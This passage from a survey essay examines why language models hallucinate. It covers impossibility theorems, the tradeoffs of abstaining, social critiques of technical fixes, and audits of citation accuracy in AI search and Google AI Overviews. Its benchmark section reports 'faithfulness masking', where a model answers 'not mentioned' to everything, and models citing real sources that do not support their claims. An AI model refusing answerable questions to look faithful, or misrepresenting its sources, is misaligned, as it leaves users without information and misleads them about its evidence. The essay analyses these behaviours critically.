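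Some errors occur even when the question requires no outside information. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1. Models receive words as tokens, in this case perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly, but such reasoning cannot supply a fact absent from the model's training data, such as a person's birthday.

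Doubts about retrieval predate this argument. In February 2024, when several technology executives were presenting retrieval as the answer to hallucinations, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that it might help somewhat but "certainly won't come close to eliminating them". He described answers from Microsoft's Copilot that linked to a nonexistent YouTube playlist. Following the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he argued that reliable retrieval would need a very accurate tool for checking whether an answer and its source have the same meaning. He saw no reason to think such a tool would be easier to build than human-level AI.

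Marcus has turned out to be partly right. Systems with search make far fewer errors than they used to, though partly because the models themselves have improved. Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that automatic comparison with sources has also become accurate enough to be useful in training, though it is less accurate than Marcus had in mind.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) go further than Kalai and colleagues, arguing in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. In their formal setup, a model is a computable function, meaning a procedure that always finishes and gives an output. A "ground truth" function gives the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

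The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. It lists all the models and all the questions, and then builds a truth that contradicts each model somewhere. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
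| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The correct answer to Question 1 is set to the opposite of Model 1's answer, and likewise for Model 2 on Question 2 and Model 3 on Question 3, so every model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an endless list of models. For questions with many possible answers, Xu and colleagues also choose each correct answer to differ from the answers of every model up to that point in the list. The fifth model is then wrong on the fifth question and every later one.

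The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models. Real facts, such as birthdays, capital cities and drug doses, aren't constructed this way, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often a model will get them wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that, with enough good data, errors can become too rare to matter.

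*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, concludes from the proof that models cannot completely correct themselves, and that retrieval and human intervention are therefore indispensable. Retrieval may well be indispensable, but the proof is a weak reason for thinking so, because it also applies to a model combined with a fixed database, which is still a computable function.

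OpenAI responds to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by arguing that models "can abstain when uncertain". But Xu and colleagues' formal definition allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. Their proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must assert falsehoods.

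Another of Mohsin and colleagues' theorems concerns whether a given computer program will ever finish running. They show that a model which must answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only a finite number, a programmer could correct those cases with a lookup table and obtain a program that was always right, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Here too, the model cannot abstain. Mohsin and colleagues treat refusal as a different kind of failure, because it shows that the model is incomplete.

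They also argue that a model with finite memory cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it must lose some. This argument is closer to everyday use than the puzzles about programs, and it is a good reason to keep facts in documents outside the model. Retrieval also has limits, they say, because extra passages can crowd out the relevant ones.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how far the inevitability claim holds when a system may abstain. A system that always abstains makes no errors, so he asks how many questions an error-free system can answer. His example is a formal theory of arithmetic, in which some statements can be proved, some can be disproved, and some can be neither. No computer program can say yes to every provable statement, say no to every disprovable one, and always give some reply. Its yes answers would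 separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians proved decades ago that no program can do this. An error-free system must therefore abstain on some questions that have a settled answer.

The result is a limit on coverage. Imamura presents it as an application of known mathematics and says that it does not estimate the error rates of real models. The limit does not apply to simpler arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a procedure can settle every question. It also does not apply to a finite list of birthdays, since a program could store them all.

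A different result raises a more practical problem for abstention, because a model can hold back only if it can tell what it does not know. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies a system that must tell random facts from non-facts with too little memory to store all the facts exactly. Under a standard training objective, the best such system gives the same high confidence to every fact and to a fixed share of the non-facts. If there were 1,000 facts and 100,000 non-facts, and the share were 1%, the system would be equally confident about 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. No confidence threshold could then block those false statements without also blocking the facts.

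This is a limit on parametric memory and on the confidence a system can draw from it. A retrieved document can help settle which answer is right because it adds information the model did not store. The result also assumes facts with no pattern, whereas real models can often detect that an entire subject is unfamiliar. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in that language, but a model that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct, which is harder.

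### The cost of abstaining

Even a model whose confidence perfectly matches its accuracy gives fewer right answers when it becomes more cautious. Suppose it is asked 100 questions and has a 96% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the other 20.

| Confidence target | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 14 | 20 |
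| 0.75 | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Raising the target from 0 to 0.5 removes 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones, a change most users would probably welcome. Raising it to 0.75 removes another 12 wrong answers but also 18 right ones, which may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film trivia. These figures are invented, but the same kind of tradeoff applies to any well-calibrated model.

A less precise answer can reduce the trade-off. A model might assign a low probability to any single date for Kalai's birthday but a high probability to autumn. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask the user a question instead of answering "I don't know", although their scoring scheme does not distinguish between these responses.

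Real models do not always abstain on the right questions. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into long texts based on Honoré de Balzac's novels and quizzed four models on the texts. Some questions required finding a stated fact, some required an inference, and others, used for a "faithfulness" score, tested whether the model would admit that information was missing. Each model took the quizzes with ordinary instructions and again with a strict warning not to make anything up.

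| Model and test | Instructions | Stated facts found | Correct inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, all text lengths | Ordinary | 99.4% | 93.6% | 86.7% |
| | Strict | 98.7% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, all text lengths | Ordinary | 96.4% | 95.8% | 74.1% |
| | Strict | 90.3% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, longest text, facts clustered near the middle | Ordinary | 60% | 60% | 80% |
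| | Strict | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, ChatGPT-5-mini has a perfect faithfulness score but found none of the facts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking." A model that answers "not mentioned" to every question never invents anything, so it looks faithful even when the text it was given contains the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern in several of the tests with scattered facts, getting full marks for faithfulness but few or no correct answers.

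The results for scattered and clustered facts come from a single quiz per condition, so the percentages are uncertain, and all four models were small or inexpensive and have been overtaken by newer systems. The averages over all text lengths rest on 100 quizzes for each set of instructions. There, the strict warning made DeepSeek more faithful with almost no loss on stated facts, while ChatGPT-5-mini lost about six percentage points on them. At that model's maximum text length, the loss was 17 points, from 89% to 72%. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore lower one model's score on stated facts much more than another's, and a faithfulness score alone would not show the difference.

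## The view that the remaining problems are social and cultural

Better search, training and scoring can make a model's output more accurate. Some writers doubt that accuracy is enough, because they trace much of the harm to the people and institutions that build, sell and use these systems. Sarkar treats even absurd answers, such as the advice to eat a small rock a day, as a social problem.

Discussions of this view often conflate four arguments, though a reader can accept one without accepting the others. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical chatbot that has perfect safeguards. Its retrieval finds a reliable page whenever one exists, every claim it makes is supported and correct, and it says "I don't know" when it finds nothing. Its moderation blocks everything that the operator's policy forbids and nothing else. Each argument implies that something would still go wrong,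 but they differ on what.

### Models as cultural and social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's output during training.

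Millions of people cannot coordinate using every detail of one another's lives, so institutions compress the detail. A price compresses what producers and buyers know into one number, and a census compresses a population into categories. These summaries are lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the discarded detail from them. Farrell and colleagues describe a large model as a similarly lossy summary of the material it learned from.

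A summary can discard details that matter much more to some people than to others. Farrell and Shalizi give a historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and then mixed good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a more profitable grade. The farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how, since the mixture met the standard for its grade.

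A chatbot with perfect safeguards could cause a similar loss. Developers train models to perform well on average, which favours common cases over rare ones. Farrell and Shalizi draw on Daniel Berliner's work on public consultations, where language models are good at grouping comments into broad themes but poor at spotting a rare, unexpected point. Suppose a city receives 10,000 comments on a planned bridge. Nearly all concern traffic or cost, but one comes from an engineer who noticed that the design blocks a flood channel. A summary that covers only traffic and cost could be accurate in every sentence and break no rule, and the city could still build a dangerous bridge.

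Retrieval weakens part of this argument. A model may not retain an obscure fact, but a search tool can fetch the one page that contains it. The system must still select which pages to fetch and which points to repeat, and it can lose information at either step. The argument also does not establish that models lose more than people do. An official with a week to read 10,000 comments might also miss the engineer's comment. Farrell and colleagues treat this comparison with human workers as an open technical question.

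They argue less convincingly that hallucinations are "endemic" because models have no conception of truth and falsity. The newer of OpenAI's two small models, compared earlier, declined to answer many questions that it would probably have got wrong, so it can use some signal that its answer would be unreliable, even if it has no conception of truth. The argument about lossy summaries does not depend on their claim about truth.

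Farrell and colleagues argue that the political questions matter at least as much as the technical ones. Print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and banking acquired deposit insurance. People inside and outside these industries had to work to establish these institutions, which varied in effectiveness and needed continual revision. Farrell and colleagues expect AI to need similar efforts.

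### Harm that depends on the user

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a narrower argument about misuse, using the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. An honest manager could send the same words. The email is dangerous because of the attachment, which the model has no access to.

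A filter based only on the text of a request has to treat identical requests alike. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an email, and five of them are fraudsters. The filter can block everyone, including the 995 honest users, or let all five fraudsters through. More accurate text analysis would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the fraudsters from the honest users.

Perfect retrieval could help the fraudsters. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. Accurate details about the victim's project would make such an email more convincing. Accuracy does not prevent propaganda either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist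 could ask a chatbot for accurate summaries of real news stories, then add misleading context.

More context would help a model judge a request, but supplying it creates security risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model would need extensive access to personal information to judge a user's intentions. This conflicts with the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and it gives attackers more data to steal. An attacker can also split the work into harmless-looking tasks, such as reading public profiles and drafting a message, and keep the overall plan in separate software.

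Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where an attack would do its damage. Email scanners and browser warnings can stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Companies can also review accounts later, when an investigator may have hundreds of requests to examine, and perhaps the attack itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge limits to their argument. They want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual abuse imagery of children. They also exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from the argument, and agree that studying the models makes sense there. Their argument is therefore a poor objection to work on accuracy. A wrong drug dose is wrong whoever asks for it, although the harm still depends on whether somebody takes the drug.

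### Problems that a better filter would not solve

Critics also object to technosolutionism, the habit of defining a problem by the part that technology can fix. A harmful event often has several causes, including a badly written rule, an overworked reviewer, a company's need to grow and a weak filter. Because a technical team can work on the filter, people define the problem as the need for a better filter and overlook the other causes.

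*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) looks for social and cultural causes of moderation failures on social media. Blackwell held design workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. They agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. Blackwell attributes companies' failure to achieve this partly to exploitative working conditions, too little spending on safety and the pressure to operate worldwide. Companies that want one set of rules for every country tend to write vague rules that reflect Western assumptions, and a filter that enforced those rules perfectly would still miss whatever they overlook.

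Even a perfect filter would work only if its owner were willing to use it. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would significantly reduce automated detection on its platforms. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he halved its workforce, cut nearly a third of its trust and safety team and reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. Blackwell cites research that found the average proportion of hate speech on the platform had quadrupled within weeks. The changes at Twitter came too close together for the figure to show which one mattered most, but management chose all of them.

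Some harms involve no bad output. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and flagged about 575,000 as discussing harm from AI. One growing theme was grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. An output filter cannot prevent this harm, because it comes from the company's decision to end the service. In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the software had flagged did not concern AI harm, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general public. The posts are therefore better evidence that such harms exist than of how common they are.

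The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* extends the criticism to model testing. It argues that even well-executed evaluations cannot by themselves prevent harm where people use AI, and that the necessary expertise often lies outside the companies that build it. For instance, a hospital pharmacist may know that nurses read drug doses from a small screen that cuts off the last line, which a test of the model would not reveal.

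Blackwell's findings need some adjustment before they apply to chatbots. Social media companies moderate what other people write, whereas an AI company can also retrain the system that produces the text. Her workshops also record what practitioners believe about the causes of failure but do not measure how much each cause contributes.

### Fluent text without a duty of care

Two papers from 2024 argue that language models in effect guess, and that this is wrong even when most of the guesses are right, as it would be for a pharmacist choosing doses. One paper criticises the kind of text the models produce, and the other criticises the companies that provide them.

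In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the word "hallucination". They borrow "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. In a passage quoted in a Language Log post about the paper, Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about either, but does deceive people about what he is doing. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's text looks as if it aims at truth, although the program cannot be concerned with truth. Their criticism covers correct answers as well as false ones, so it would still apply if the chatbot had perfect safeguards.

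They also argue, in their July 2024 *Correction*, that connecting a model to a database doesn't work because training the model on the database merely changes the probability of each word in the output. Retrieval grounding doesn't train the model, but the retrieved documents also affect the answer by changing these probabilities.

This is a weak argument against retrieval. Changing probabilities is enough to make true answers much more common, as the scores of models with web search show. Signé and colleagues' method also relies on such changes to guarantee exact quotations. A device can be useful without caring about truth. A thermometer's maker can test it, and its owner can rely on it.

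Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, shift attention to the developers of the models. They use the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be too small for anyone to notice. Suppose a chatbot dates a minor treaty two years too early. A student copies the date into an essay, a website repeats it, and later models are trained on the website. Wachter and colleagues fear that many such errors will gradually degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform.

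Existing law covers little of this. Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, which carries the Royal Society's news release, explains that legal duties to be truthful often do not apply to private companies. Existing duties cover people or platforms, and a chatbot is a hybrid of the two. Wachter and colleagues propose that providers have a duty to reduce careless speech, and that the public be involved in how providers align models with truth.

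A chatbot with perfect safeguards would produce far less careless speech, because it would make no factual errors. It could still select facts in a biased way or give millions of people the same account of a disputed event. The question of who controls that account would also remain. In the Communications of the ACM article *LLM Hallucinations*, Mittelstadt says that correcting models with human feedback gives providers "a lot of power" to decide what is true or appropriate to discuss. This concern could grow as chatbots become more reliable, since people would have less reason to check their answers elsewhere.

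### Where the four arguments conflict

Critics who take a social view disagree about whether better technology helps. Hicks and colleagues reject the database as a solution, but Wachter and colleagues include technical measures in their proposal. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where they work, these include fact checking and confidence scores in a model's output. They also suggest an approach close to retrieval grounding, which Mittelstadt explained to Communications of the ACM: using models to convert source material from one form to another instead of as stores of knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour technical defences, but want most of them outside the model.

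Another disagreement is over whether a model is an agent. Farrell and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat it as one. But bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense, requires an agent, because it involves deceiving people about one's purpose. If a model is more like a library catalogue, it makes little sense to blame it for indifference to truth. Hicks and colleagues can reply that their charge requires only a lack of concern for truth, but a catalogue lacks that too, and nobody calls its entries bullshit. The accusation makes more sense against a company that presents unchecked text as knowledge, which is roughly Wachter and colleagues' position.

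There is also disagreement about who should be responsible. A duty of truthfulness falls on providers, whereas email scanning falls on many other organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, but see no legal tool to make developers bear them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue against restricting which models companies can release, and prefer to spend on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it needs many agencies to work together. Their objection to release restrictions does not rule out a duty on providers to reduce false statements.

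The critics disagree most sharply about whether society should adapt to AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and demand that technology fit around them. They want institutions to reform, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of excessive caution. The education writer Audrey Watters takes nearly the opposite position in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She argues that calling AI "normal" presents its spread as inevitable progress and distracts from who holds power, and that people can still refuse it. In her view, schools would still have to decide whether to use a chatbot even if it worked perfectly.

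### The engineers' replies

Defenders of the engineering view can object that people call a problem "social" until a technical fix works, and then call it technical. If critics sort the cases only after seeing the results, no technical success can count against their view.

*AI safety is not a model property*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to its rule. After a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented, Narayanan and Kapoor amended the piece to call the case an excellent example of the rule. They also accept that many developers sensibly make their models refuse all nude images. So although the rule correctly describes what a model can know, a fix at the level of the model can still be worthwhile in a case the model cannot judge.

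Technical changes also alter social outcomes. Email scanners have improved over two decades and protect people who know nothing about fraud. Encryption made online banking and shopping possible, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe. Politics mattered too, because the American government restricted encryption until court rulings and executive action removed the limits. In content moderation, a better classifier could spare low-paid workers from viewing hundreds of disturbing items a day. Blackwell notes, however, that such classifiers depend on other low-paid workers to label their training data.

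Some engineers would reject the division between technology and context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. An engineer could similarly limit a hospital chatbot to certain drugs, staff and screens, and test it under those conditions. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor have identified a reason to do more engineering, focused on the context of use. This argument is weaker for a general chatbot, whose makers cannot list every use in advance.

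*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Its position differs from theirs mostly in emphasis. In their 2025 essay, they credit training with reducing harmful and biased output, and they never claim that work on models is useless.

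Historical comparisons can also be challenged, because the institutions that brought print and markets under control may be a poor guide if AI differs in kind from both. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This objection weakens confidence in remedies borrowed from the past, but it does not show that technical remedies would be enough.

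### Evidence that would count against the social view

Farrell and Shalizi say openly that they are not trying to test their approach against accounts centred on human-level AI. They think such a test would be unfair, because a complex description is almost bound to be more accurate than a simple one. This makes the social view as a whole difficult to refute, though its separate arguments are easier to test.

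| Argument | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues: models are lossy summaries that serve rare cases badly | Models find rare and new points in public comments as reliably as common ones |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: misuse depends on context that models lack | Changes to models alone greatly reduce losses from phishing, without blocking honest email |
| Blackwell: business pressures undermine moderation | Better filters bring a lasting fall in harm at companies whose staffing, rules and incentives stay the same |
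| Wachter and colleagues: providers need a legal duty to reduce careless speech | Careless speech falls as quickly without such a duty as with one |

Hicks and colleagues apply the charge of bullshit to true statements as well as false ones, so no error rate, however low, could refute it. The charge is better understood as a judgment about how companies should present these systems than as a prediction about what the systems will do.

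ChatGPT's major factual errors became much rarer between GPT-4o and GPT-5-thinking without the legal duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, so companies evidently have other reasons to reduce visible errors. But OpenAI's figures do not cover biased selection or the slow spread of small mistakes, which are central to the idea of careless speech. Mittelstadt concedes that the long-term effect on society is "really difficult to measure", so a lack of measured damage would be weak evidence against the argument.

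A stronger test would vary both the technology and the institution. A health service could randomly assign clinics to use an older or a newer model, with or without a nurse checking every answer. Suppose the nurse's check reduced harmful errors from 40 to 10 per 10,000 answers with the older model, but only from 5 to 4 with the newer one. Most of the check's benefit would then have disappeared as the technology improved, as the engineering view predicts. If the check still removed three-quarters of the errors with the newer model, or if the remaining errors were mostly ones that only a nurse could recognise, the result would support the social view.

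## Does retrieval make answers true to their sources, and are the sources right?

People can rely on a cited answer only if it matches its sources and the sources are right. Retrieval grounding guarantees neither. Search has made invented sources much rarer, but AI systems still cite real pages for claims those pages do not contain. On some subjects, the pages themselves are false, planted or out of date.

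### When a page and the model's memory disagree

A retrieved page and a language model's parametric memory both affect the probability of each possible next token, and no separate part of the model chooses between them. The page has its effect through the prompt, and memory through the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a museum that used to close at five now closes at six. Most of the model's training text gives the old time, so without retrieval the model is four times as likely to write "five" as "six". The system then retrieves the museum's website, which states the new time clearly and multiplies the odds of "six" by 20. The odds are now 20 to 4 in favour of "six", so the model gives the right time in about 83% of its answers. If the page mentions only "longer summer hours", it might only double the odds, and the model would still write "five" two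 times out of three. These numbers are invented, and real models don't apply a single multiplier, but the example shows how a vague page can fail to correct an error that a clear page would fix.

Retrieved text can strongly affect a system's answers. When Lewis and colleagues gave their system a copy of Wikipedia from the wrong year, it rarely named the right leader, which suggests that it usually relied on the documents over what it had learned in training.

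A model can also add detail that the cited page lacks. In an example from Fan and colleagues' test, HalluHard, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and stated that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but SimpleQA's creators wanted questions whose answers would not change over time. The invented detail sounds plausible, and a reader would have to open the paper to notice the mistake.

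Pages that cover the right subject but lack the answer may be especially risky. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined more of the questions about invented items and made up more answers about the obscure ones. They suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right. A page that lacks the answer could also lead a model to guess, because it supplies names and context that make a guess plausible.

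### From missing sources to misread ones

In early 2025, AI search tools often failed to point to the right page. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes a test of eight tools that February. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

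The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers.

Companies have since replaced these tools, and the Tow Center ran each query only once, so its figures are of little use for judging current products. They are more useful for showing what went wrong at the time, which was largely reference failure. Later that year, 22 public broadcasters and other public service media tested four assistants on the news. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 31% of more than 3,000 answers had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant factual errors.

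HalluHard, from February 2026, separates reference failures from content failures. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. The model under test answers, a second model asks two follow-up questions, and the instructions demand citations each time. For every subject except coding, a judging system then works through the answers:

1. It extracts individual claims together with the sources cited for them.
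2. It searches the web for each source and fetches the full text, including PDFs.
3. It decides whether the source exists and matches the citation.
4. It decides whether the source contains what the model claimed.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either of the last two checks. In coding, where citations are rare, the judge instead marks a whole response as a hallucination if it includes an invented package, function or installation command. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims by hand. The judge's decisions matched theirs 97% of the time for references but 88% for content, so the content figures are less certain.

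| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding. These increases could be chance, since each rate comes from at most 1,500 legal claims or 600 coding responses.

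The legal result matters because companies sell AI research tools to lawyers. Magesh and colleagues assessed leading tools of this kind in a 2025 study. The results may not apply to current products, but Fan and colleagues reused 200 of the study's questions with newer models. Even with search, both models failed on about a third of their legal claims.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail both checks, so the rates overlap. The last row of this table is all failures minus reference failures, which gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

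| Per 100 claims on research questions | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failures | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Content failures | 73.8 | 51.6 | 83.9 | 29.5 |
| Claims with either failure | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Real source that does not support the claim | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, search removed most of the missing sources but barely changed the last row, and nearly half of its claims still cited a real work that did not support them. Because many more of its claims now had a real source, the share of those claims that the source did not support fell from 66% to 49%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

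The models' choice of sources probably explains part of this difference. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2-thinking retrieved research papers more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, which it could read. When a model sees only a paper's title and abstract, it probably fills in the details from memory.

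This is why Fan and colleagues consider content failures more tractable than errors about obscure facts. They expect answers to improve with more computing time and with tools that fetch and read the underlying documents. Opening a PDF is an ordinary engineering problem, so their optimism seems justified. But citing encyclopedias is only a partial solution, since an encyclopedia may lack the detail a specialist needs. Fan and colleagues are less hopeful about obscure facts because new ones keep appearing.

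A model's own mistakes can also become source material, because its earlier answer stays in the prompt and affects the next one much as a retrieved page would. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test, so current rates may well be lower.

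### Two audits of AI Overviews

Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose. Two other teams examined AI Overviews, the answers that Google shows to more than two billion people.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages.

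The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims and failed to support 11.0%. For 4.1% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with one another. For another 7.0%, none of the pages addressed the claim. (These two figures do not add up to exactly 11.0% because of rounding.) According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google responded that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and can combine the results of several related searches. This reply is weak because Xu and colleagues had compared each claim with all the cited pages they could read.

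The 11.0% figure may still be too high, because the team did not collect text from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. If those pages supported every claim they might have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Live information also led to some claims being wrongly counted as unsupported. An overview might give the correct temperature from a weather feed, but the temperature had changed by the time the software saved the cited page. Only 48% of claims about climate, a category full of weather searches, were supported.

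Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and Google showed overviews for 96.4% of them. A classifier called HallOumi compared statements in the overviews with the pages cited for them, and classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported. Human coders were more lenient on a sample of 100 statements, so the team corrected the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%.

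When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, one overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it. In addition, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Nearly one in ten overviews cited no source at all, and this was more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

### Why the two audits disagree

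On these figures, 43% of cited statements about health lack support, about four times the rate in the other audit. The two audits used different methods, which makes a gap likely.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, mostly under six words | Health questions averaging 44 words |
| Unit | Single claims, about 13 per overview | Longer statements, about 7 per overview |
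| Compared with | All readable pages that the overview cited | Pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, with a correction |
| Supported | 89.0% | 56.7% |

Health as a topic does not explain the gap between the audits. Xu and colleagues found that support was highest for health, at 94.8%, though this figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. Support did fall from 52.2% on their least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex, but that drop is small compared with the gap between the audits. Their main results also held when they included only single questions of 44 words or fewer.

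The size of the unit probably matters more. The health overviews averaged about 283 words, or roughly 41 words per statement, which is enough for several claims. If a statement contains three claims and each has an independent 89% chance of support, all three are supported only 70% of the time (0.89³). That figure is close to the top of Agnoli and colleagues' margin of error. The real effect is probably smaller, because unsupported claims tend to occur together.

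The teams also defined support differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues required support from the page linked to that claim. If an overview cites three pages, and a statement links to the first but is supported only by the third, only Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Agnoli and colleagues' method is more useful to a reader who wants to check one sentence about a drug by following its link.

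### Unsupported claims occur together

Even a low error rate per claim can affect many answers. If an overview has 13 claims and each has an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that all 13 have support is:

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

Only about 22% of overviews would then be fully supported. Xu and colleagues found almost twice as many, 41.9%.

Part of the difference comes from variation in the length of the overviews, which ranged up to 64 claims. Short overviews have fewer claims that could be unsupported. If half had 6 claims and half had 20, the average would still be 13, but about 30% would be fully supported.

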